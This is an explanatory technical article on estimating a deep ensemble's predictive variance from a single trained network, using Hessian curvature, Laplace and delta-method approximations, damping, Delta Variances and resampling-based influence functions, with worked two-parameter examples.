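# Estimating the predictive variance of an ensemble from the loss curvature of one trained network

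## What an ensemble's disagreement measures and how curvature can stand in for it

Uncertainty quantification in machine learning estimates how far to trust each prediction. One common estimate is the predictive variance, which is the variance of the prediction at one input across models that training could have produced. The standard way to estimate it for neural networks is to train a deep ensemble, a group of networks with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, and measure how much their predictions vary. This is simple and effective, but it requires a training run for each network. Some post-hoc methods aim to estimate the variance from a single trained network, without changing or repeating its training. They combine the prediction's sensitivity to each parameter with the curvature of the training loss, which measures how tightly the data constrain the parameters.

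### Why networks trained on the same data disagree

Training starts from random parameters and adjusts them on small batches of examples, taken in random order, to reduce a loss that measures the misfit on the training data. A neural network's loss has many low points, and different starting parameters lead to different ones. Two models can therefore disagree even when trained on exactly the same data, as *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared image classifiers that started from different random parameters. The final parameter vectors were essentially at right angles to each other, and the networks reached similar accuracy but labeled a good share of the images differently.

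A training pipeline is underspecified when it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, where a whole subspace of solutions fits. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photograph collection ImageNet, varying only the seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so the copies were interchangeable by the usual test, but two copies gave different labels to 16% of the test images on average. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation of accuracy grew to 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, a test set of familiar objects in unusual settings, pairs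 of copies disagreed on 51% of images, compared with about 25% for ImageNet images from the same classes.

A small random difference between networks can be enough to make them disagree. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 medical-imaging networks, 50 for each setting. The networks in a setting started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, which used 1,000 of these networks, a significance test distinguished only two from the best network in their group. Yet the share of test cases with conflicting diagnoses ranged from 1.2% for one architecture on blood-cell images to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. Part of this gap is probably due to the size of the training sets, which had 546 images for ultrasound and nearly 12,000 for blood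 cells.

The number of equally good models is not a reliable guide to how much they disagree. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks and varied one source of randomness at a time: the initial weights, the order of the data, or dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). Varying the initial weights often left fewer networks within a fixed margin of the best accuracy, but those networks often disagreed more. Checking whether a particular prediction is stable therefore requires comparing the networks' predictions on that input.

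### What disagreement says about error

If two classifiers give the same image different labels, at least one of them is wrong. Two networks that each have an error rate of ε can therefore disagree on at most a share 2ε of the images, and they may disagree on none. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the disagreement rate in practice is close to ε. They trained pairs of networks on the same dataset with different seeds and counted disagreements on unlabeled images. On the CIFAR-10 image benchmark, the test error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

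The rate at which two networks disagree provably equals their test error, on average over training runs, if the ensemble is well calibrated, meaning that the share of networks choosing a label equals the frequency with which that label is right. For example, suppose that 80% of the networks label each image in a set "cat" and 20% label it "dog", and that 80% of the images are cats and the rest dogs. A network picked at random is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and two networks picked at random agree with probability 0.68 by the same sum, so the error and disagreement rates are both 0.32. The proof assumes calibration and doesn't explain why ensembles of neural networks should be calibrated.

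Disagreement is also useful for individual cases. Lockfisch and colleagues formed ensembles of two, five and ten networks that answered only when all members agreed and otherwise left the case to a human expert. The ensembles answered fewer cases and got a larger share of those right. However, the networks consistently misclassified some chest X-rays. An error that every member shares does not increase the variance, so low variance is weaker evidence that a prediction is right than high variance is that it is wrong.

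In the vocabulary of the field, the spread estimates epistemic uncertainty: uncertainty about the right prediction that more data or knowledge could remove. Its counterpart, aleatoric uncertainty, is noise in the outcome itself. The two separate neatly in the paper that established deep ensembles as an uncertainty method, by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. For a numerical outcome, each of M networks predicts a mean μₘ and a noise variance σₘ². The combined prediction has mean μ* = (1/M) Σ μₘ and variance

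σ*² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + [(1/M) Σ μₘ² − μ*²].

The average of the σₘ² is the noise that the networks predict in the outcome. The bracket is the variance of their means, which is the predictive variance. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that this split depends on the modeler's choices, since the same variability can move from one term to the other when the input features or the class of model change.

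A deep ensemble captures only part of the epistemic uncertainty. Its members share one dataset, so it measures seed variance, which comes from random initialization and data order, but not resampling variance, which comes from having drawn one training sample rather than another. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried giving each network its own bootstrap sample, a dataset of the original size drawn with replacement. Performance got worse, and they attribute this kind of loss to such a sample containing only about 63% of the distinct examples.

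### What an ensemble costs

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks as a default. In *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances*, Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2025) note that K networks need K times the training, K times the memory, and K evaluations for every prediction. The simplest curvature-based estimate adds no training, doubles the memory, and needs one gradient computation per prediction. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still rate deep ensembles as the gold standard for quality but place them among the most computationally demanding methods. Almost no one can train several copies of a large language model, and Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, add that the original training data are usually unavailable too. The lack of training data also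 affects curvature methods, since the training loss is a sum over those data.

### The loss around one trained solution

Write θ for the vector of all p parameters, f(x, θ) for the prediction at input x, L(θ) for the training loss and θ* for the parameters at the end of training. If training has converged, the slope of the loss at θ* is close to zero, and a second-order Taylor expansion gives the loss after a small parameter change δ:

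L(θ* + δ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here H is the Hessian, the p × p matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to parameters i and j.

The Hessian is symmetric, so it has p mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. Each is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue λ is the curvature of the loss along it. A step of length t along an eigenvector changes the loss by ½λt². A step of 0.1 therefore adds 0.5 to the loss when λ = 100, but only 0.0000005 when λ = 0.0001. A direction with an eigenvalue near zero is called a flat direction.

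High curvature along a direction means that the training data strongly determine the parameters along it (Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues, 2021, *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics*). Deep networks have few such directions. Dawid and colleagues report that in classification problems their number is roughly the number of classes minus one, and that the vast majority of the Hessian's eigenvalues are close to zero. A few are usually slightly negative, because training tends to stop at a saddle point rather than a true minimum.

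Models that differ only by small steps along flat directions, where the loss has little curvature, have almost the same training loss, so the data give almost no reason to prefer one over another. Because of this underspecification, a single trained network is surrounded by others that fit the data about equally well. These nearby networks don't include all the good models, though. Fort and colleagues found that networks sampled around one solution made much more similar predictions than networks from separate random starts.

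### From parameter spread to predictive variance

To turn uncertain parameters into an uncertain prediction, one needs the prediction gradient g(x): the vector of derivatives of f(x, θ) with respect to every parameter, taken at θ*. For a small change δ,

f(x, θ* + δ) ≈ f(x, θ*) + g(x)ᵀδ.

Now let δ vary across a set of models with covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each parameter, and the other entries record how pairs of parameters vary together. The term f(x, θ*) is the same for every model in the set and contributes no variance. What remains is the variance of a weighted sum, Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢ gⱼ Cov(δᵢ, δⱼ), and in matrix form

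predictive variance at x ≈ g(x)ᵀ Σ g(x).

Statisticians call this step the delta method. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method* (2019) describes its two ingredients as parameter sensitivity, g, and parameter uncertainty, Σ. A parameter adds variance at a given input only if the prediction there depends on it and the data leave it uncertain. The formula may be inaccurate if the models in the set lie far from θ*, because a linear approximation to f can be poor there.

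The gradient is easy to get because the software that trains a network already computes derivatives of this kind. The covariance Σ is harder, because it has p² entries and because someone has to decide which set of models it should describe. Schmitt and colleagues treat the resulting methods as a single family whose members differ in their choice of Σ. Inverse-curvature methods set Σ to H⁻¹, so the parameters vary most where the loss curves least. Resampling methods approximate, without retraining, the covariance that the parameters would show across networks retrained on bootstrap samples. Flat-direction methods, which Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019) introduced in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, let the parameters vary equally along all flat directions and not at all along the others.

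### An example with two parameters

A linear model with two parameters, f(x, θ) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, is small enough to work through the formula by hand. The loss is half the summed squared error over four training examples, and the parameters θ* = (1, 0) minimize it.

| Training input | Label | Fitted prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −0.1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, 0.1) | −1 | −1 | 0 |
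| (−1, −0.1) | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Because the model is linear, the prediction gradient is the input itself, g(x) = x, and both expansions above are exact. The Hessian is the sum of xxᵀ over the training inputs. Its diagonal entries are 4 × 1² = 4 and 4 × 0.1² = 0.04, and the off-diagonal products cancel, which leaves H = diag(4, 0.04). The eigenvectors are therefore the two parameter axes, and the loss around the fit is

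L(θ* + δ) = 1 + 2δ₁² + 0.02δ₂².

Raising θ₁ by 1 increases the loss from 1 to 3, while raising θ₂ by 1 increases it only to 1.02. The second coordinate of every training input is either 0.1 or −0.1, so even a large change in θ₂ barely changes any prediction on the training data. The four examples therefore provide a lot of information about the effect of x₁ and very little about the effect of x₂.

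That uncertainty affects predictions only at some inputs. At the test inputs (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), the fitted model predicts 1 each time, whereas the model with θ = (1, 1), whose training loss is only 2% higher, predicts 1, 2 and 0. If s₁ and s₂ are the variances of the two parameters and c is their covariance, the general formula gives predictive variances of s₁ at (1, 0), s₁ + s₂ + 2c at (1, 1) and s₁ + s₂ − 2c at (1, −1). The last two differ only if c is nonzero in the chosen Σ.

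Random seeds can produce this kind of spread. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.25 brings θ₁ to its final value in one step but shrinks θ₂ by only 1% per step, so after 100 steps θ₂ still has about 37% of its random starting value. Copies of the model that stop there agree exactly at the test input (1, 0) and scatter at the other two. If they trained for several thousand steps, their parameters would all converge to (1, 0), the loss's only minimum. The ensemble's disagreement would vanish, but the Hessian would still be diag(4, 0.04).

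## Variance from the inverse of the curvature

The fully trained copies of the two-parameter model agree everywhere, yet the four training examples constrain θ₂ only weakly. The inverse of the Hessian expresses this weak constraint as a variance. Bayesian and frequentist arguments give the same formula but interpret it differently. The variance describes the range of parameters that remain plausible given the one dataset in the Bayesian argument, and how much the fitted parameters would vary across datasets from the same source in the frequentist one.

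### The Laplace approximation

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters before any data arrive. The posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, the probability of the observed outcomes given the parameters, and rescaled to integrate to one. Ordinary training losses fit this scheme. If each outcome is the network's prediction plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², the negative log-likelihood is the summed squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. A classifier's summed cross-entropy loss is already the negative log-likelihood. A squared penalty on the weights corresponds to a Gaussian prior, so minimizing the penalized loss finds the parameters with the highest posterior density.

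The full posterior of a neural network is too complicated to compute. The Laplace approximation, which David MacKay applied to neural networks in 1992, replaces it with a Gaussian around the trained solution. Write U(θ) for the negative log posterior and A for its Hessian at θ*. The posterior density is proportional to exp(−U), and the same quadratic expansion as for the loss makes it approximately proportional to exp(−½ δᵀAδ). That is a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance A⁻¹. If the prior is so broad that it adds no curvature, A equals H/σ² for the squared-error loss, and

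predictive variance at x ≈ σ² g(x)ᵀH⁻¹g(x).

For a classifier with summed cross-entropy, the factor σ² disappears. Edeling and Coveney (2026) stress in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* that the Gaussian shape comes from cutting off the Taylor expansion at the quadratic term. The real posterior may have many peaks, and the approximation describes only the region around one of them.

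The two-parameter example has residuals 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the noise variance, taken as the average squared residual, is 0.5. The parameter covariance is 0.5 × diag(1/4, 1/0.04) = diag(0.125, 12.5). The predictive variance is 0.125 at the input (1, 0) and 0.125 + 12.5 = 12.625 at (1, 1). The predictions of fully trained copies do not vary across seeds, so the Laplace variance does not estimate the seed variance here.

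### The delta method

The frequentist argument needs no prior. Suppose that some true parameters θ₀ generated the data and that θ* maximizes the likelihood of n independent examples. Let A again be the Hessian of the negative log-likelihood. A different sample would give a slightly different loss and a different minimum. To first order, the displacement from θ₀ to that minimum is −A⁻¹ times the gradient of the sample's loss at θ₀. The gradient is a sum of n random contributions, and if the model is correctly specified, its covariance equals the expected Hessian, which A approximates. The fitted parameters therefore have covariance of approximately A⁻¹AA⁻¹ = A⁻¹. If the model is misspecified, the middle factor does not cancel, and the result is the sandwich covariance on which resampling methods rely.

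*The Implicit Delta Method* (Kallus and McInerney, 2022) gives the classical form of this result. As n grows, √n(θ* − θ₀) approaches a Gaussian with covariance I⁻¹, where I is the Fisher information, the expected curvature of the negative log-likelihood per example. The prediction then has variance gᵀI⁻¹g/n, and an interval of 1.96 standard deviations on either side contains the true value in about 95% of samples. This guarantee requires I to be invertible, which it is not when the network has exactly flat directions.

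Their own method gets the same variance without inverting a matrix. It adds a small multiple ε of the prediction to the log-likelihood, refits the model, and divides the change in the prediction by ε. For the input (1, 1) in the example, the refit raises θ₁ by 0.125ε and θ₂ by 12.5ε, so the prediction rises by 12.625ε and the variance is 12.625. On this reading, a prediction is uncertain if this small addition to the log-likelihood changes it a lot.

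The formula also needs the noise variance σ², which Kallus and McInerney estimate by the average squared residual. Linear regression usually divides the summed squared residuals by the number of examples minus the number of parameters. In the example, that gives 2/(4 − 2) = 1 instead of 0.5 and doubles every predictive variance. This correction makes no sense for a network with more parameters than examples, because the divisor would be negative. But if the network has memorized its training data, the average squared residual is near zero, which pushes the predictive variance toward zero at every input.

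### The contribution of each direction

Let vⱼ be the eigenvectors of H and hⱼ their eigenvalues, with λ now reserved for damping. In these coordinates the inverse of H is a set of reciprocals, and the predictive variance becomes a sum:

σ² gᵀH⁻¹g = σ² Σⱼ (vⱼᵀg)² / hⱼ.

Each term in the sum is the squared sensitivity of the prediction along one direction, divided by the curvature there. At (1, 1) in the example, both sensitivities are 1, so the sum is 1/4 + 1/0.04 = 25.25, and 99% of it comes from the flat direction. At (1, 0), the sensitivity to θ₂ is zero, so the flat direction contributes nothing. When sensitivities are equal, the flattest directions contribute most. In a real network, small errors in the many near-zero eigenvalues change the result greatly.

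### Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix

A negative Hessian eigenvalue would contribute a negative variance. Weight decay adds a constant to every eigenvalue, but this does not always remove the negative ones. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method* reports on 16 copies of a digit classifier that were trained with weight decay and differed only in their random initial weights. The largest eigenvalues were stable across copies, but the smallest eigenvalues and the number of negative ones varied greatly.

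The usual remedy is to drop the part of the Hessian that can be negative. For a network with one output and the squared-error loss, the chain rule gives

H = Σₙ g(xₙ)g(xₙ)ᵀ + Σₙ rₙ ∇²f(xₙ),

where rₙ is the prediction minus the label at training example n and ∇²f(xₙ) is the matrix of second derivatives of the prediction. The Gauss-Newton matrix G is the first sum alone. It has no negative eigenvalues, because vᵀGv = Σₙ (vᵀg(xₙ))² is a sum of squares, and computing it takes only first derivatives. For a classifier, each term also includes the curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the network's raw outputs, which is diag(p) − ppᵀ for predicted class probabilities p.

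Dropping the second sum is harmless when the residuals are small, but residuals of exactly zero would be a sign of overfitting, so Edeling and Coveney also give another justification. For the network's first-order expansion in its parameters, the second derivatives are zero, so G is the exact Hessian of the loss. The two-parameter example is already linear in its parameters, so G and H are equal there.

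If the sum of squares vᵀGv is zero along a flat direction v, no prediction on the training data changes along v to first order, and predictions for similar inputs probably change little. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method*, most of the estimated uncertainty for ordinary test images came from the directions with the largest eigenvalues, because the sensitivity fell to zero along the others. An image unlike the training data was sensitive to many flat directions. Its uncertainty score exceeded that of every training image, but the estimate from only the 1,500 steepest directions had not reached its full value.

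### Why sampled weights fail and a linearized network does not

Drawing weights from the Gaussian posterior, running the network with each draw, and averaging the predictions often gives poor results for neural networks. The smallest two-layer network shows why. Let f(x, θ) = θ₁θ₂x, with the single training example x = 1, y = 1 and the trained solution θ* = (1, 1). The prediction gradient there is (1, 1), so the loss has zero curvature along the direction v = (1, −1)/√2. A step of length s along v changes the prediction from 1 to (1 + s/√2)(1 − s/√2) = 1 − s²/2, but the quadratic approximation to the loss does not capture this change. If the Gaussian has variance 1 along v, the average prediction over that direction is 0.5 at x = 1, where the trained network correctly predicts 1.

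The problem comes from combining the curvature of one model with the predictions of another. G is the curvature of the expanded network, so the consistent choice is to predict with the expanded network too:

f_lin(x, θ) = f(x, θ*) + g(x)ᵀ(θ − θ*).

This is the linearized Laplace approximation. In the product network, f_lin does not change along v. In general, the mean of f_lin is the trained network's prediction and its variance is exactly gᵀΣg, so no sampling is needed. f_lin is linear only in the parameters, so it can still be a nonlinear function of the input.

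Edeling and Coveney compared sampling with linearization on a network with 2,701 parameters, fitted to noisy samples of a sum of two sine waves. They let the weights vary only along the directions with the highest curvature, and added directions until the prediction intervals covered a target share of held-out points. With 1,000 training points, sampling needed 43 directions to cover 90%, and the average prediction no longer followed the data well. Linearization restored the fit, but its intervals covered only about 40% of the held-out points at a nominal 95%, even with the maximum of 50 directions. The omitted directions are probably part of the reason, since each contributes zero variance. Also, an interval for the underlying function should narrow as data accumulate, while the scatter of noisy observations around the function stays the same.

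A 2026 variant, Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, skips the distribution over parameters. They add the network's own prediction ŷ at x to the training data, refit, and estimate the probability density of that prediction from the changes that follow:

log p(ŷ | x, data) ≈ Δ log-likelihood + Δ log prior − ½ Δ log det A.

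The last term is the change in the log determinant of the curvature. For regression with a fixed noise variance, the new example has zero residual, so the parameters don't change and the curvature grows by ggᵀ/σ². The determinant grows by a factor of 1 + v/σ², where v is the variance from the inverse curvature, and the density becomes 1/√(2π(σ² + v)). In the two-parameter example this is 0.50 at (1, 0) and 0.11 at (1, 1). With fixed noise, the new formula only expresses the old variance as a density. It can give a different answer when the network also predicts the noise level, because an example with zero residual lowers the predicted noise and moves the parameters. Rodemann and colleagues report better-calibrated predictions than the classical Laplace approximation on a range of regression tasks. Refitting for every prediction takes a lot of computation, so they also derive a version that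 approximates the refit.

### From raw outputs to class probabilities

A classifier converts its raw outputs, the logits, into probabilities with the softmax function. Let g_c be the gradient of the logit for class c, and let ḡ = Σₖ pₖgₖ be the average of these gradients over classes, weighted by probability. The chain rule gives p_c(g_c − ḡ) as the gradient of the probability p_c, and so

Var(p_c) ≈ p_c² (g_c − ḡ)ᵀ Σ (g_c − ḡ).

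With two classes and one logit, the variance of the predicted probability reduces to p²(1 − p)² gᵀΣg, where gᵀΣg is the variance of the logit. If the logit has variance 4, the probability has a standard deviation of 0.5 when p = 0.5 but only 0.02 when p = 0.99. Because of the factor p²(1 − p)², a low variance may mean only that the classifier is confident. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method* attributes the curved relation between probability and uncertainty in its results to this factor. Even so, its uncertainty estimates were higher on average for false positives than for true positives.

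The formula can also give impossibly large variances. A quantity between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25, but at p = 0.5 the formula exceeds this when the logit variance is above 4. An alternative is to treat the logit as Gaussian and average the probability over its distribution. For two classes, a standard approximation to this average divides the logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the logit variance. With v = 4, a probability of 0.99 falls to about 0.95. For several classes, the methods that Rodemann and colleagues review include an extension of this approximation and a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities.

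### Damping as a prior

G has no negative eigenvalues, but it does have eigenvalues of zero, so it may have no inverse. Damping adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue:

predictive variance at x ≈ σ² Σⱼ (vⱼᵀg)² / (hⱼ + λ).

Adding the penalty ½λ‖θ‖² to the loss adds λ to the curvature in every direction. A Gaussian prior that gives every parameter the variance σ₀² = σ²/λ has the same effect. Along a direction with high curvature, the data determine the variance and λ hardly matters. Along a perfectly flat direction, the variance equals the prior variance, σ²/λ.

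In the two-parameter example, a damping of 1 changes the covariance to 0.5 × diag(1/5, 1/1.04), or about diag(0.1, 0.48). The predictive variance at (1, 1) falls from 12.625 to about 0.58, while at (1, 0) it falls only from 0.125 to 0.1.

| Damping λ | Prior variance σ²/λ | Variance at (1, 0) | Variance at (1, 1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 0.125 | 12.625 | 101 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.125 | 10.12 | 81 |
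| 0.1 | 5 | 0.122 | 3.69 | 30 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.58 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.086 | 2.4 |

With λ = 1, the prior variance of θ₂ is 0.5 and its posterior variance is 0.48, so the four examples reduce the variance by only about 4%. Most of the 0.58 therefore reflects the choice of λ. The two inputs keep the same order in every row, but this is not guaranteed. As λ grows, the estimate approaches σ²‖g‖²/λ, so the order of the inputs comes to depend on the length of their gradients and not on the curvature.

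The equivalence with a prior is incomplete, because a prior centered on zero would also move the solution, in this case from θ₁ = 1 to θ₁ = 0.8. Edeling and Coveney note that practitioners commonly keep the trained weights, which is exact only if training used a matching weight penalty.

### Choosing λ and the absolute scale

If training included a weight penalty, its rate is a natural value for λ. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method* sets both to 0.01 for its classifiers. But people usually choose weight penalties for accuracy, and a penalty that gives accurate predictions may not reflect uncertainty about the weights.

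Bayesian statistics can also choose the prior variance from the data by maximizing the evidence, the probability of the observed outcomes averaged over the prior. Edeling and Coveney derive the condition

‖θ*‖² = Σⱼ (σ₀² − σⱼ²),

where σⱼ² is the posterior variance along direction j. The squared size of the trained weights must equal the total reduction in variance that the data bring about. For the two-parameter example, the solution is a λ of about 0.48, and the variance at (1, 1) is about 1.07. Nearly all of that comes from θ₂, yet the prior variance that produces it depends mainly on the size of θ₁, because the two parameters share one prior. When Edeling and Coveney applied the method to all the weights of a network, the many flat directions drove the prior variance too high. They therefore restricted it to a small number of high-curvature directions.

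Another option is to tune λ on held-out data. Schmitt and colleagues tried powers of ten from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁹ and chose a separate λ for each predicted quantity. The wide range suggests that theory gives little guidance on the size of λ for a large network. A λ chosen this way is a calibration setting, so the resulting variance no longer comes from the curvature alone.

Software often minimizes the mean loss over the N training examples, whose Hessian is N times smaller than that of the summed loss. Inverting the mean-loss Hessian without correcting for this factor multiplies the undamped variance by N. In the example, where N = 4, the variance at (1, 1) would be 50.5 instead of 12.625.

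Edeling and Coveney propose using the mean loss because the standard posterior becomes very narrow along high-curvature directions as N grows. On a concrete-strength dataset with 1,030 samples, three directions were enough for 90% coverage with the mean loss, whereas 50 directions gave only about 60% with the summed loss. The mean loss did worse on a network that generates molecules as strings of characters. Of 10,000 strings, 8,692 were valid with the trained weights alone. Varying the weights along three directions left 8,732 valid with the summed loss, but only 4,435 with the mean loss. With the mean loss, the covariance also no longer shrinks as 1/N, as the delta method requires. The resulting intervals may be useful, but they do not estimate how much the parameters would vary from one training set to another.

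### Three covariance estimates for one classifier

The scale is therefore uncertain, but the ranking of inputs may be more reliable. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method* tests this on two small image classifiers, one with 93,322 parameters for MNIST digits and one with 122,570 for CIFAR-10 photographs. It computes each uncertainty with the inverse Hessian, with the inverse of a matrix built from the outer products of the per-example loss gradients, and with the sandwich estimator that combines the two matrices, using the same damping throughout.

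The choice among these matrices made almost no difference to the ranking of images by estimated standard deviation. When the researchers regressed one estimate on another, the squared correlation was between 0.990 and 1.000 on both training and test images. The slopes ranged from 0.75 to 1.22, so the absolute levels differed by up to about a quarter.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all three estimates use the same gradients of the class probabilities and the same λ, and the Hessian and the outer-product matrix are equal in expectation if the model is correctly specified. A shared error, such as ignoring other solutions far from θ*, would not lower the correlation. The images with the highest scores tended to have unusual perspectives or rare colors, which supports the ranking of the estimates but not their scale. A timed comparison of the delta method with the bootstrap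 is a more direct test.

### Delta Variances

Schmitt and colleagues call their family of estimates Delta Variances, and argue that the usual covariances are still meaningful when the Bayesian assumptions fail. Their F is the average outer product of the per-example loss gradients, and their H is the Hessian of the average loss. Each covariance in the table includes a factor of 1/N.

| Covariance | Bayesian meaning | Meaning without a posterior |
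|---|---|---|
| H⁻¹ | Laplace approximation | How far a false training example at x would move the prediction there |
| F⁻¹ | Large-sample posterior of a correct model | How unusual the gradient at x is among the training gradients |
| H⁻¹FH⁻¹ | Large-sample posterior of a misspecified model | How much the prediction depends on individual training examples |

When a training example is added at x with a small weight and a label that is wrong by some amount, the prediction at x moves, to first order, by the weight times the error times gᵀH⁻¹g. With the summed loss of the two-parameter example, gᵀH⁻¹g is 0.25 at (1, 0) and 25.25 at (1, 1). The derivation requires an invertible Hessian, bounded second derivatives and a solution that has converged locally, but not a Gaussian posterior. For a neural network, gᵀH⁻¹g therefore measures how easily one prediction can be changed, which is not the same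 as the variance of an ensemble.

Replacing g with the gradient of any other quantity u that depends on the same parameters gives the variance of u, with the same Σ. Suppose a model estimates a one-year survival rate of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The ten-year rate is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Its derivative with respect to the one-year rate is 10 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 6.3, so its standard deviation is about 0.063.

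Schmitt and colleagues tested this idea on a reduced version of GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the global weather six hours ahead and uses each forecast as input for the next. They estimated the uncertainty of quantities such as rainfall over an area, or the cube of the wind speed as a stand-in for wind power, up to five days ahead. Two network architectures and 126 quantities made 252 cases, each with about 6,000 test forecasts from 2018 to 2021. To save computation, they used only the diagonal of F. They compared the method with an ensemble of ten networks and with ten dropout samples from one network.

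On average, the ensemble gave the best estimates, and Delta Variances gave similar ones with much less computation. The researchers scored each method by the correlation of its estimates with the actual errors, by how fast the average error fell when they removed the most uncertain forecasts, and by the likelihood of the observed weather. The first two scores do not depend on the absolute scale of the variance. For the third, they fitted a constant noise term and a scaling factor on earlier data, which largely removes the effect of scale. The test therefore supports using the estimate to rank forecasts. Every score compares the estimate with the forecast error, so the test does not check whether it equals the variance of the ten networks on any given forecast.

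## Imitating retraining on resampled data

The inverse Hessian describes how the fitted parameters vary across datasets only if the model's assumptions about the noise are right. The bootstrap avoids those assumptions by measuring the spread of predictions across networks trained on resampled datasets, but each network requires its own training run. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, proposed Resampling Uncertainty Estimation (RUE), an algorithm that simulates the retrained networks using only the loss gradients and the Hessian of one trained network.

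### Simulating a bootstrap from one network

A bootstrap sample amounts to a set of weights on the original examples. Let ℓᵢ(θ) be the loss on example i and R(θ) any penalty on the parameters. Training on the weighted data minimizes

J(θ, w) = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) + R(θ).

The original training run used the weights w₀ = (1, 1, …, 1). A bootstrap sample instead weights each example by the number of times it appears in the sample. With four examples, the weights (2, 0, 1, 1) mean that the sample contains example 1 twice and leaves out example 2.

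The implicit function theorem turns a change in the weights into a change in the parameters. It applies if the loss and the penalty are twice continuously differentiable and the Hessian H of J is invertible, and it guarantees that near w₀ the trained parameters are a smooth function of the weights. Write L, without an argument, for the matrix whose column i is the gradient of ℓᵢ at the trained solution θ*. A small change dw in the weights changes the gradient of J by L dw, and a small change dθ in the parameters changes it by H dθ. The gradient at the end of training has to stay the same, so the two changes must cancel, which gives dθ = −H⁻¹L dw. Using this derivative for the whole step from w₀ to the bootstrap weights gives

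θ_w ≈ θ* − H⁻¹L(w − w₀).

RUE then works as follows:

1. Compute H⁻¹L once.
2. Draw n examples with replacement and count them to get w.
3. Compute θ_w from the formula and run the network with these parameters on the test inputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and take the variance of the predictions at each test input.

Each column of −H⁻¹L is an influence function, a first-order estimate of how the trained parameters would change if one training example got slightly more weight. Schmitt and colleagues trace the idea to Hampel (1974) and to the closely related infinitesimal jackknife of Jaeckel (1972). Koh and Liang applied influence functions to neural networks in 2017 to find which training examples affected a prediction. RUE multiplies each example's influence function by the change in that example's weight and adds up the results.

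The two-parameter example shows the size of the approximation error. With the weights (2, 0, 1, 1), only example 1 contributes, because example 2 has zero residual and so zero loss gradient. The gradient for example 1 is (−1, −0.1), so the formula moves the parameters from (1, 0) to (1.25, 2.5). Refitting on these weights gives about (1.17, 1.67). The formula moves the parameters in the right direction but too far, because it uses the Hessian of the original data, which differs from that of the resampled data. The problem is worse for one bootstrap sample in eight, where all the inputs lie on one line through the origin. A refit then has no unique solution, but the formula still returns an answer.

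Four examples are an extreme case. With more data, a bootstrap sample moves the parameters less, and the error shrinks quickly because it is of the order of the squared parameter change, according to *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025). That paper uses smoother random weights that never drop an example entirely, and reports predictive distributions that nearly match those from full retraining.

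### The sandwich formula

If the predictions are close to linear in the parameters, there is no need to draw any weights. In a bootstrap sample, each weight has variance 1 − 1/n and each pair of weights has covariance −1/n. When the loss gradients sum to zero, as they do at a minimum without a penalty, the 1/n terms cancel and the covariance of θ_w is H⁻¹LLᵀH⁻¹. Hence

predictive variance at x ≈ g(x)ᵀH⁻¹LLᵀH⁻¹g(x).

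This is the sandwich covariance from the delta method, with H⁻¹ as the bread and LLᵀ as the filling. With squared error, the loss gradient of example i is its residual rᵢ times the prediction gradient g(xᵢ), and the formula becomes a sum over the training examples:

predictive variance at x ≈ Σᵢ rᵢ² [g(x)ᵀH⁻¹g(xᵢ)]².

The term in brackets measures how strongly example i affects the prediction at x, and its square measures the similarity between the two inputs. This similarity depends on the trained network, so two inputs that look different can count as similar. A prediction has high variance if the network fits similar training examples badly. Schulam and Saria call this the local fit criterion and contrast it with the density criterion, which depends only on whether there are similar training examples. The inverse curvature reflects density but not local fit.

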